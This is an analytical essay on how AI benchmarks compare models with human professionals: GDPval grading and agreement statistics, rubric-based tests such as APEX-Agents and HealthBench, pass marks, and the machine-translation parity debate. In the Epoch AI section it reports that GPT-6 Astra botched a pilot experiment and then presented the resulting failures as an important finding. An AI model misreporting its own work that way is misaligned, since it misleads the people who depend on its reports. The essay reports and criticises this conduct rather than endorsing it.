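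Tests also leave out some dull work, such as passing a file to the right office, where there is little disagreement about what counts as success. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research finding that public servants spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions that call for discretion, compared with administration and coordination. They also point to failed government systems, including one for Dutch benefits. Critics blamed these failures on too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. Testing those steps requires a simulated office, which takes a lot of work to build.

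GDPval is a partial exception to the argument, because its graders are professionals who choose the deliverable they prefer. The test therefore doesn't need an answer key and can include work such as a slide deck or a marketing plan. But its detailed requests settle some disputes in advance. Two accountants may disagree about whether a client needs a one-page summary or a full report, but they can both grade the work once the request specifies a one-page summary. Shortening the prompts reopened some of these questions, and GPT-5's results got worse.

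To test the argument directly, researchers would need to ask professionals how far they agree on what counts as doing each O*NET task well, then check whether benchmarks favour the tasks with the most agreement. None of these studies did this. The argument is plausible and fits benchmarks' neglect of management and of dealing with people. But test makers also choose tasks for their commercial value and ease of simulation, and nobody has separated these effects.

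### Whether part of a job can stand for the rest

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test need not include every part of a job. A doctor can learn about all of a patient's blood from a small sample because blood is much the same throughout the body. Similarly, if lawyers who draft well also tend to negotiate well, a drafting test gives some evidence of negotiating skill.

How well this works depends on the correlation between the parts. Suppose a test perfectly measures a part of the job that should have a weight of *w*, and the rest has a weight of 1 − *w*. If workers vary equally on both parts, and the parts correlate at *r*, the correlation between the test and performance on the whole job is (*w* + (1 − *w*)*r*) / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*). The table shows this correlation for a test that covers a fifth of the job, and the chance that the test ranks two random workers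 correctly.

| Correlation between the tested and untested parts | Correlation between the test and the whole job | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 83% |

If the correlation between the parts were 0.5, a test of a fifth of the job would agree with a complete measure as often as two supervisors agree with each other, which is respectable for such a small sample. The general factor in job performance gives some reason to expect positive correlations like this among people, although the evidence for it comes mostly from supervisors' ratings rather than measures of disputed work.

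There is less reason to expect this of AI systems. Wang and colleagues found that AI agents did best at self-contained mental work and at producing output, and struggled with finding information and coordinating with others. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may perform more evenly across these kinds of work.

AI systems can rank differently even on two samples of similar tasks. Mercor has added tasks to GDPval, and its leaderboard lists scores on both the public set and the extended one.

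| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on the extended set, and only four of the ten pairs of models keep the same order. The five models are all strong and have similar scores, so some reordering is expected, and both sets would presumably rank all five above a model from 2023. Every model also scored 13 to 27 points lower on the extended set. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones.

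A test that covers only part of a job can track AI progress well and still be a poor way to tell when AI has matched professionals. Even if its scores correlate highly with performance in the whole job, the correlation only shows that the test ranks systems in the right order, not how close they are to a professional's level. Suppose every new model improves at both drafting and negotiating, but negotiating always lags two years behind. A drafting test would rank the models perfectly for the whole job, but anyone who relied on it would conclude two years too early that AI had matched lawyers.

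### Stating what a score covers

If the gaps can't be filled soon, test makers can at least describe them. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every report on a benchmark should name the work activity, specify the setting, and score the work product.

Hua and colleagues think test makers usually describe work at the wrong level. "Law" covers too many activities, and "summarization" is only part of one. They therefore used 12,464 O*NET task statements to draw up a list of 18 activities that recur across occupations, including analysis, inspection, advising, coordination and record-keeping.

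Specifying the setting means reporting the system's materials and tools, its role, the decisions it was allowed to make, and the stage at which it joined the work. If the test makers supplied the right documents, a high score is weak evidence that the system could have found them. The work product is whatever the next person in the process would receive. For a revised document, this might include the new text, its sources and a record of the changes, so that a colleague could check it.

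Hua and colleagues examine a GDPval task in which the AI system takes the role of a federal grants manager and creates a tool for assessing the risk of applicants. They interpret a good result as evidence about inspection and design rather than about the ability to manage grants, because the graders saw only the finished tool. Nobody used it to review an application, approve a grant or create an audit trail. They are just as cautious in interpreting results from a programming task in another benchmark, APEX-SWE, in which the system writes a script that uploads a file to cloud storage. Automatic tests check that the script works, but nobody reviews who has access to the file or plans how to undo a mistake.

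Such reports would make exaggerated claims easier to spot and would take little effort compared with building a new benchmark. They would not reveal everything that is missing, because a list of activities drawn from O*NET has the same gaps as O*NET. Hua and colleagues also leave open how to sample tasks and how far graders agree. Even if a report stated precisely that the product is a risk assessment tool for federal grants, two experienced grants managers could still disagree about whether it is a good one.

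## Asking experts which piece of work is better

Two grants managers may disagree on a score for a risk assessment tool but still agree that it is better than another one. OpenAI relied on this when it designed the grading for GDPval, in which experts choose between a professional's work and an AI model's.

GDPval comes closer than most benchmarks to testing whether AI matches professionals, and OpenAI has treated the results as evidence about human-level AI. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan, the GDPval paper's first author, calls the benchmark "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI".

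### How the comparison works

The grader for an accounting task is another accountant, with at least four years of experience. The grader reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more deliverables without knowing who or what produced them. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that one deliverable is the work of the professional who wrote the task and the rest come from AI models. The grader marks each AI deliverable as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, and writes down the reasons. A comparison takes over an hour on average.

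The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognized an AI's work might have scored it lower out of suspicion or higher out of enthusiasm, and nobody knows how often either happened.

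For the original results, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Testing one model therefore took nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total, and about 2,000 hours of experts' time. The nine comparisons for a task are not independent, because they all use the same human deliverable. If the professional did unusually poor work on it, the model has an advantage in all nine.

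The score also depends on whether ties count as wins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists two scores from the public leaderboard, one for wins alone and one for wins plus ties. OpenAI's headline figures are wins plus ties, so a model can reach 50% even if it loses slightly more often than it wins. Suppose a model's work is as good as the professionals', and graders declare a tie in 10% of comparisons. The model then wins 45% and loses 45%, so the model and the professionals each score 55% with ties included.

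### Results since 2025

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, even the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, was below 50%, at 47.6% with ties included. Scores then rose quickly.

| When | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| 2026 conference poster | Top model | About 74% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
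| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The conference paper is already out of date compared with its poster. In the abstract, Patwardhan and colleagues describe the best models as "approaching" industry experts, and they still give the 47.6% figure in the text. On the poster, they write that the best models now "match or exceed" expert quality.

The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also reports 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not say there who graded the work or how much the graders agreed, so readers cannot check whether the exact figures are comparable. Still, the rise from 47.6% is so large that different graders are unlikely to account for all of it.

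OpenAI has since moved away from comparing its models with professionals on GDPval. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead reports results from GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark that ranks models against one another. When OpenAI's executives welcomed the public to the AGI era in September 2026, the table of professional benchmarks in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included neither version.

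### Who grades GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA on the same 220 public tasks. Each model does each task once, with access to a web browser and a command line. Judges compare the work of two models at a time without knowing which is which. The company uses these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, which work like chess ratings.

In late November 2026, the top three models in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* were Claude Opus 5.5 with 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so their order means very little. Even if the ratings were exact, a lead of nine points would give an expected score of only 51%.

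The ratings have no fixed zero, so the company sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates the others relative to it. The ratings compare models with each other on these tasks, but the leaderboard has no entry for human professionals, so a rating of 1866 does not by itself show whether a model is better or worse than an accountant.

The judges are AI models, at least in the version that OpenAI cited in July. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* refers to a "judge panel". According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an article in an online encyclopedia, the company replaced its single AI judge in June 2026 with three that take turns. The article also reports that the June version included a human reference point, with professionals' deliverables rated at about 1000. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports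 that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, objected at the time to the AI judges and to the unclear basis of the human rating.

If a professional's rating is 1,000, we can compare the AI judges' verdicts with OpenAI's earlier figures. In July, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 1,494 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.5 should score about 94% against a professional, and Gemini about 45%.

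| Model | Wins or ties against professionals, April 2026 | Expected score implied by GDPval-AA, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 45% |

On the same 220 tasks, one grading puts Gemini 3.1 Pro comfortably ahead of professionals and the other puts it slightly behind. The April figures count a tie as a full win, while Elo counts it as half. But ties would have to make up nearly half of all verdicts to explain Gemini's drop, and they can't explain why GPT-5.5 went up. The gap could come from the different tools Artificial Analysis gave the models, or from AI judges favoring different things than human experts do.

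OpenAI built an AI grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less when it judged the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier findings that models favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. OpenAI made the grader public as an experiment but did not use it to replace experts.

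### What 71% agreement means

The same comparison often gets different verdicts from different human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders agreed 70.8% of the time, which they round to 71%. They calculate this by giving each verdict a score *H*, which is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

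1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

over pairs of graders who judged the same deliverable. Two graders who give the same verdict count as 1. If one prefers the model and the other the professional, they count as 0. If one declares a tie and the other does not, they count as half, so 71% is not quite the share of identical verdicts.

Much of the 71% agreement would occur even if graders decided by tossing coins. If verdicts split evenly between the model and the professional, with no ties, two graders would agree 50% of the time by chance. If a fifth of the verdicts are ties and the rest split evenly, the formula gives 52%.

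The usual way to correct for chance is to divide the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for graders who toss coins and 1 for graders who always agree. For GDPval it is (0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.42, so the graders achieved 42% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Even this figure may be too high, because chance agreement rises when verdicts are lopsided. If a model wins only 30% of the time, two graders who vote at random in those proportions will agree on 58% of comparisons (0.3² + 0.7²), and the corrected figure falls to 0.31. Several models in the original test won much less than half the time, including GPT-4o (12.5%) and o3 (35.2%).

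Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, and thought this was because those models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is probably part of the reason, but some of the increase comes from lopsided verdicts, since random voting at GPT-4o's win rate would produce 78% agreement.

Patwardhan and colleagues considered the standard chance-corrected statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, less suitable because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss. But statisticians have long had a weighted version of kappa for ordered scores. Correcting for chance would also have made the gap between the AI grader and the human experts clearer. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Measured from a chance level of 50%, those figures become 16 and 21 points, so the grader's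 agreement above chance is about three-quarters of the experts'.

Two supervisors agree 73% of the time on which of two workers is better, and graders agree about as often. One might have expected graders to agree considerably more, since they all see the same work.

### Second opinions on GPT-5's losses

Patwardhan and colleagues also took a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. The most common answer was that it was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including roughly 3% for work that would be catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

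The 23% is about what one would expect from the agreement rate, so it doesn't show that the original graders were unfair to GPT-5. If graders disagree 29% of the time, half of those disagreements should be losses that a second grader would call wins, which is 14.5% of all comparisons. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second grader should reverse 14.5/61, or 24%, of the losses.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-5's wins, which the new experts did not examine. These were about 39% of the comparisons, so a second grader should reverse 14.5/39, or 37%, of them. Re-rating every comparison would have left the win rate roughly unchanged, but it would also have shown that one expert's verdict on any single report or spreadsheet is weak evidence of the next expert's.

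The severity ratings show how bad each loss is, whereas a win rate counts a narrow loss the same as one that would put a patient in hospital. A professional whose work was slightly better than a rival's on most days and catastrophic on 3% of them would have a good win rate but would not stay in the profession for long.

### Appearance and accuracy

Graders may disagree partly because they care about different things. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy, such as following instructions carefully and getting calculations right. Claude had the higher overall score, but a panel that cared less about layout might have put GPT-5 first.

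Scores also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for slide presentations, 46% for PDFs and 45% for spreadsheets, but only 14% for plain text, compared with 22% for GPT-5. This pattern would fit if polished formatting helped Claude win more often. But plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different work, so they may have been harder for the models.

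An experiment with GPT-5 gives better evidence, because the tasks stayed the same. At first, over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Better formatting may not explain the whole increase, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness and be less wordy, but most of the instructions were about formatting.

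Whether those 5 points are a fair reward depends on what one thinks good work is. Most clients would be right to object to a report full of black squares. But a well-formatted spreadsheet with a wrong total can do more damage than a badly formatted one with the right total, and a grader in a hurry will notice the formatting first. The win rate suffers from criterion distortion if graders give appearance more weight than the client would, and from criterion contamination if appearance should not count at all.

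Patwardhan and colleagues had an AI model sort graders' written reasons into categories, and the most common complaint was that a model had not fully followed the instructions. Graders cited factual errors in only 2% to 3% of samples. Either the models made few factual errors, or graders did not catch them. An hour or two may not be enough to check work that took professionals nearly seven hours on average to produce.

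### How grading errors change a win rate

Suppose for now that all graders share one standard, by which one deliverable in every comparison is better. Suppose also that there are no ties and that each grader independently picks the wrong deliverable with probability *e*. Two graders agree if they are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Setting this equal to 0.71 gives an *e* of about 0.18, so under these assumptions a grader gets nearly one verdict in five wrong.

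Now let *w* be the model's true win rate, the share of comparisons in which its work really is better. The model receives a win when its work is better and the grader is right, or when its work is worse and the grader is wrong. The reported win rate is therefore

*w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e*

| True win rate | Reported win rate when *e* is 0.18 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 76% |
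| 100% | 82% |

Random grading errors make both weak and strong models look closer to parity. If a model's work is better 90% of the time, the errors turn more wins into losses than losses into wins, which lowers its measured win rate. They raise the measured rate of a model whose work is better only 20% of the time, because most of its comparisons are losses that graders could mistake for wins.

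Errors in supervisors' ratings tend to cancel out in an average because some are too high and others too low. But when experts give only a verdict of "better" or "worse", a mistake can only lower the score of a model whose work is better every time. Collecting ten times as many verdicts would produce a very precise estimate of 76% for a model whose true win rate is 90%.

Using the majority verdict of three graders on each deliverable reduces the error rate from 18% to under 9% and raises the 90% model's reported rate to about 83%. GDPval already collects three verdicts on each attempt, so OpenAI could publish majority results without paying for more grading.

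The formula can't be reliably run backwards to work out the true win rates behind the published ones, because some of the published figures are impossible under its assumptions. Every model should score between 18% and 82%, yet GPT-4o won 12.5% and GPT-5.5 has 84.9%. Ties account for some of this, since the 84.9% includes them, and the April graders may have been more consistent. The most likely problem is the assumption that graders make mistakes equally often in every comparison. They surely make fewer when one deliverable is much better than the other, as it often would be with a model as weak as GPT-4o or as strong as GPT-5.5.

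So the table shows the direction of the bias, but only roughly its size. The bias is smallest around 50%, where errors in the two directions balance, so Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would change little if graders were perfect. But graders who could not tell good work from bad would also give any model a score of about 50%, so a claim of parity needs to be reported with the graders' agreement rate. GDPval's agreement rate of 71% is well above chance, so its graders were not guessing.

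### When the graders have different standards

The formula gives the wrong answer if graders disagree because they want different things. In that case, there is no single "true win rate" for grading errors to distort. In a simple example, graders show the same 71% agreement even though none of them makes a mistake.

Suppose graders compare a model's work with a professional's on 100 tasks. On 42 tasks, one deliverable is better in every respect, and all the graders choose it. The model's is better on 21 of these. On the other 58, the model's deliverable looks better, but the professional's is more accurate. Half the graders put appearance first and half put accuracy first, so they split evenly on all 58.

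Two randomly chosen graders agree on all of the first 42 tasks and, on average, on half of the other 58, so they agree on 71 of the 100. The model wins 21 of the first 42 and half of the other 58, which gives it a win rate of 50%. No grader thinks the model and the professionals are equal, although a headline writer would call this result parity. The graders who put accuracy first think the professionals did better on 79 of the 100 tasks, and the graders who put appearance first think the model did better on 79.

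| Graders who put accuracy first | Model's win rate |
|---|---|
| All of them | 21% |
| Half of them | 50% |
| None of them | 79% |

Applying the formula for random error to this test would lead to the conclusion that graders get 18% of verdicts wrong and that the true win rate is 50%. Adding more graders from the same mix would again give 50%. A majority vote would not help either, because whichever group happened to have more graders on the panel would decide each disputed task.

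GDPval's graders are probably somewhere between these two extremes. As with the teachers and their essays, having them grade the same work again some weeks later would help to show where, but Patwardhan and colleagues report only how often graders agree with one another. We therefore can't tell from the 71% how much of the disagreement comes from careless grading and how much from different standards.

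GDPval's detailed requests settle some disputes about standards in advance, but they don't specify how many formatting faults one correct calculation outweighs.

### The claim of parity in translation

Machine translation researchers had much the same argument several years earlier. In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached human parity. They had asked bilingual crowd workers to score human and machine translations one sentence at a time, and they defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores.

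With that definition, poor judging makes parity easier to reach, because noisy scores hide real differences and a difference that nobody can detect counts as parity.

Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. They used Microsoft's translations, but this time professional translators did the judging and compared the human and machine versions directly, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents. One group judged whether the translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese.

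| What the translators judged for meaning | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |

When the translators compared single sentences, they preferred the machine's version slightly more often, but the difference was small enough to be chance. When they compared whole documents, they preferred the human version by a statistically significant margin. If wins and ties are counted together, as in GDPval, the machine's score fell from 59% to 48%, even though the translations were the same. Other translators, who judged only how well the English read, preferred the human version for both single sentences and whole documents.

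Some errors in a document can't be seen in any single sentence. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same product three different names in one article. Each name looks reasonable in its own sentence, but a reader of the whole article would be confused about how many products there are.

*Attaining the Unattainable?*, also from 2018, by Toral, Castilho and colleagues, reports two more problems. Many of the Chinese texts in the test were translations from English, which tend to be simpler and easier to translate back. When the researchers used only texts originally written in Chinese, the evidence for parity disappeared. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-expert judges did and were better at telling human from machine translations, so some of the original parity may have come from judges' errors.

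The Microsoft result was still an advance, and the systems kept improving. In 2019 the organizers of the field's main annual competition reported that some systems had matched human translators, and that one had surpassed them in translating English to German. Toral re-examined three of the language directions in 2020, giving better-qualified judges more context. He rejected every claim except that machines had matched humans in translating English to German. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark each error in the best systems' work from the 2020 competition, with the full document in view. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the competition's crowd workers, and clearly preferred the human translations.

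General-purpose language models have since overtaken many specialized translation systems. The organizers called their 2024 report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* and their 2025 report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Whether machines now match professional translators depends on the languages and the kind of text. Researchers learned from the 2018 dispute to specify who judges the translations and how much of the text they see.

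GDPval avoids the problems that undermined Microsoft's claim, because its graders are professionals in the relevant occupation and they judge a whole deliverable. But a deliverable is only part of a longer piece of work, as a sentence is part of an article. An accountant's report may look excellent by itself but contradict what the accountant told the client months earlier. To catch that, graders would have to compare several months of work for one client instead of a single report.

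## Scoring work against written requirements or a client's acceptance

In GDPval, each grader decides how to weigh an ugly layout against a correct total. Other benchmarks don't leave that decision to graders. In some, graders check the work against a rubric, a list of requirements that an expert wrote beforehand. In others, they judge whether a client would accept the work, and the score may depend on what the client paid for it.

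### How a rubric works

Mercor's benchmark APEX-Agents (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, with one member playing the client. They produced the emails, spreadsheets and slide decks that such a project would generate, then wrote 480 tasks that an AI agent can do only by using those files. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts.

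The professionals also wrote a rubric for each task, with four criteria on average. Each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of the agent's work. The professionals included only essential requirements, so the criteria did not need weights. The agent passes a task if its work meets every criterion.

An AI grader checks each criterion separately. To test it, Vidgen and colleagues had experts label 747 results without seeing its verdicts, and the grader agreed with the experts on 98.5%. Its agreement is 0.96 after the same correction for chance that gave GDPval's graders 0.42.

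In January 2026 the best model passed 24.0% of the tasks. By June the record was 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor's newest leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test, since Mercor revised the tasks and replaced the AI grader in September. The measure may also have changed. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says models are ranked mainly by the average share of criteria they meet, whereas the January and June figures count only tasks passed in full. January's best model met 39.5% of criteria on average, so the choice of measure alone can change a score by about 15 points.

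OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics to score models' medical advice. Physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a model earns points for the criteria its answers meet. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 general ones, such as whether the model should have sent the person to an emergency department, apply to many. OpenAI had physicians check models' answers against these general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases and disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

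Most cases had only two physicians, so two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. That is higher than the 71% for GDPval's graders, but more of it is due to chance, because the physicians' verdicts were split less evenly between "met" and "not met". Researchers who use HealthBench therefore report macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of criteria that both graders marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks the two gave. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". When two graders say "met" equally often, their agreement corrected for chance is 2 × macro F1 − 1. *MeditronFO* (2026) gives a macro F1 of 0.672 for physicians compared with one another, so by this formula their agreement corrected for chance is 0.34.

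| Benchmark | Who agrees with whom | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Two experts choosing the better deliverable | 71% | 0.42 |
| HealthBench | Two physicians applying general criteria | 78% | 0.34 |
| APEX-Agents | The AI grader and an expert applying specific criteria | 98.5% | 0.96 |

So a rubric does not by itself make graders agree. Physicians who apply a general criterion still have to use their own idea of a good answer, whereas anyone can check a ratio to two decimal places. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the disagreement is "inherent in the exercise" because physicians have different views of a good response. Better agreement is possible in medicine. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, an AI grader's macro F1 averaged 0.826 against two groups of physicians.

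HealthBench's usual AI grader, GPT-4.1, predicts a physician's verdict at least as well as another physician does, with a macro F1 of 0.709. This is not a demanding standard when physicians disagree so much. The comparison also covers only the 34 general criteria. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's method to Google's AI search summaries, 85% of the 41,180 criteria each applied to only one conversation. *MeditronFO* found that its own AI grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on such conversation-specific criteria, so a model's score depends partly on which AI does the grading.

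### Where the disagreement goes

Writing the standard down in advance can make grading better as well as more consistent. In a task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026), a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether she would pay less tax by selling it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date qualifies her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but she will lose it if the sale slips past August 2027, and a good adviser would warn her. GPT-6 Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time. A grader choosing the better letter might have overlooked the deadline too, but if the rubric's author thought to include it, every grader would know to check for it.

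The drawback is that whoever writes the criteria sets the standard. Suppose two partners in an accounting firm each write ten criteria for the same letter to a client. One writes eight about accuracy and two about clarity, and the other writes three about accuracy and seven about clarity. A letter that is completely accurate but impossible to follow scores 80% on the first rubric and 30% on the second. Graders could agree on every criterion in both rubrics, and if the firm uses only one, nobody sees the other score.

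An agreement figure for a rubric therefore measures how consistently graders apply the author's standard, not whether another expert would have chosen the same standard. Vidgen and colleagues had other experts redo 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, which revealed minor problems with the instructions, rubric or labels in 10% of them. This is a useful check for mistakes, but the experts did not write new rubrics for the tasks.

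People who design tests for the same job disagree about what to require. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment banking, criticizes APEX-Agents because its banking tasks take people only 1.36 hours on average, rarely require a file, and usually have fewer than three criteria. Vidgen and colleagues explain that many of these tasks end in a single number, which can be right only if many earlier steps are right. An employer who wants the number might prefer APEX-Agents, while one who wants a financial model that colleagues can reuse might prefer BankerToolBench.

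Mercor had to settle a dispute of this kind when it revised APEX-Agents. Models had been giving several answers to cover different readings of a request. Mercor (2026) concedes that this is arguably correct when information is missing, but thinks it is often a fault in professional work, because a banker would normally choose between the mean and the median instead of submitting both. Mercor had experts audit the tasks so that each has one answer that models can find, and introduced a new AI grader that penalizes hedging. These changes probably make the scores more consistent, though a client who likes to see both cases would still disagree with them.

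A benchmark team could measure the hidden disagreement by having two experts write separate rubrics for each task and counting the deliverables that pass one rubric but fail the other. None of these benchmarks reports such a figure.

### Average scores and pass marks

A rubric gives a separate result for each criterion, and those results have to be combined into a score. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes Surge AI's first DAYJOB tests, which use the strictest method, requiring the agent to meet every criterion to pass. The agent gets a short request and a folder of files, as a new colleague might. The typical rubric has about 48 criteria for healthcare tasks and 58 for finance. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing on 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, it would have passed on 62.4% and 58.3%.

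We should expect such large changes with long rubrics. If a model has a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, and its failures are independent, it has a 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, chance of meeting them all. If it is allowed to miss up to two, its pass rate rises to 81%. Real failures tend to cluster, because one wrong input can spoil ten results, but the same work can still look poor or excellent depending on the pass mark.

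Neither pass mark is clearly right, because DAYJOB's criteria all count equally. In one finance task, someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a fund's holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The agent has to decide whether the fund's reports can go to the client. Finley and colleagues point out that an agent could find the error, still give the wrong advice about when to release the reports, and pass at 95%. The strict rule would fail that agent, but it would also fail one that made a single trivial omission. Weighting the criteria would help, though choosing the weights risks criterion distortion.

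For DAYJOB: Tax, Surge AI lowered the pass mark to 95% of the criteria, but the scores were still lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 10.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (9.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (9.2%). The grader in the healthcare and finance tests was itself a Claude model, and Finley and colleagues don't report how its verdicts compare with people's, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried AI agents on his own tasks, and they failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a larger attempt that October. They gave six leading models tasks from five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee.

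The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task if a person had submitted it.

The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

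Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

An average score does not show how often the work is good enough to use. A model can average 65% by doing 65% of tasks perfectly and getting nothing right on the rest, or by meeting 65% of the requirements on every task. In the first case, an employer could give the model only the tasks it does perfectly, if those could be identified in advance. In the second, the employer would have to check and repair everything. The average is more useful for tracking progress, because it can rise for years before a single task passes.

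Epoch's result also depends on which tasks the test kept. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task that AI learns to do, the pass rate on the remaining tasks will stay near zero even as AI takes over more of the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a follow-up from November 17, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models also fell short of the employee standard.

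The difference between averages and pass rates also explains much of a July 2026 headline in The College Fix (2026), "Far from human level". The article reported that AI models had scored below 25% on job tasks in a study from the University of California, Berkeley. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), the study in question, presents a benchmark built from projects that experts in 55 fields had already completed, often over days or weeks. Many require specialized software for work such as architecture or manufacturing. Computer programs do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference. Grading often starts with a basic check, such as whether a cutting tool ever collides with the workpiece, and an agent that fails it gets zero for the whole task.

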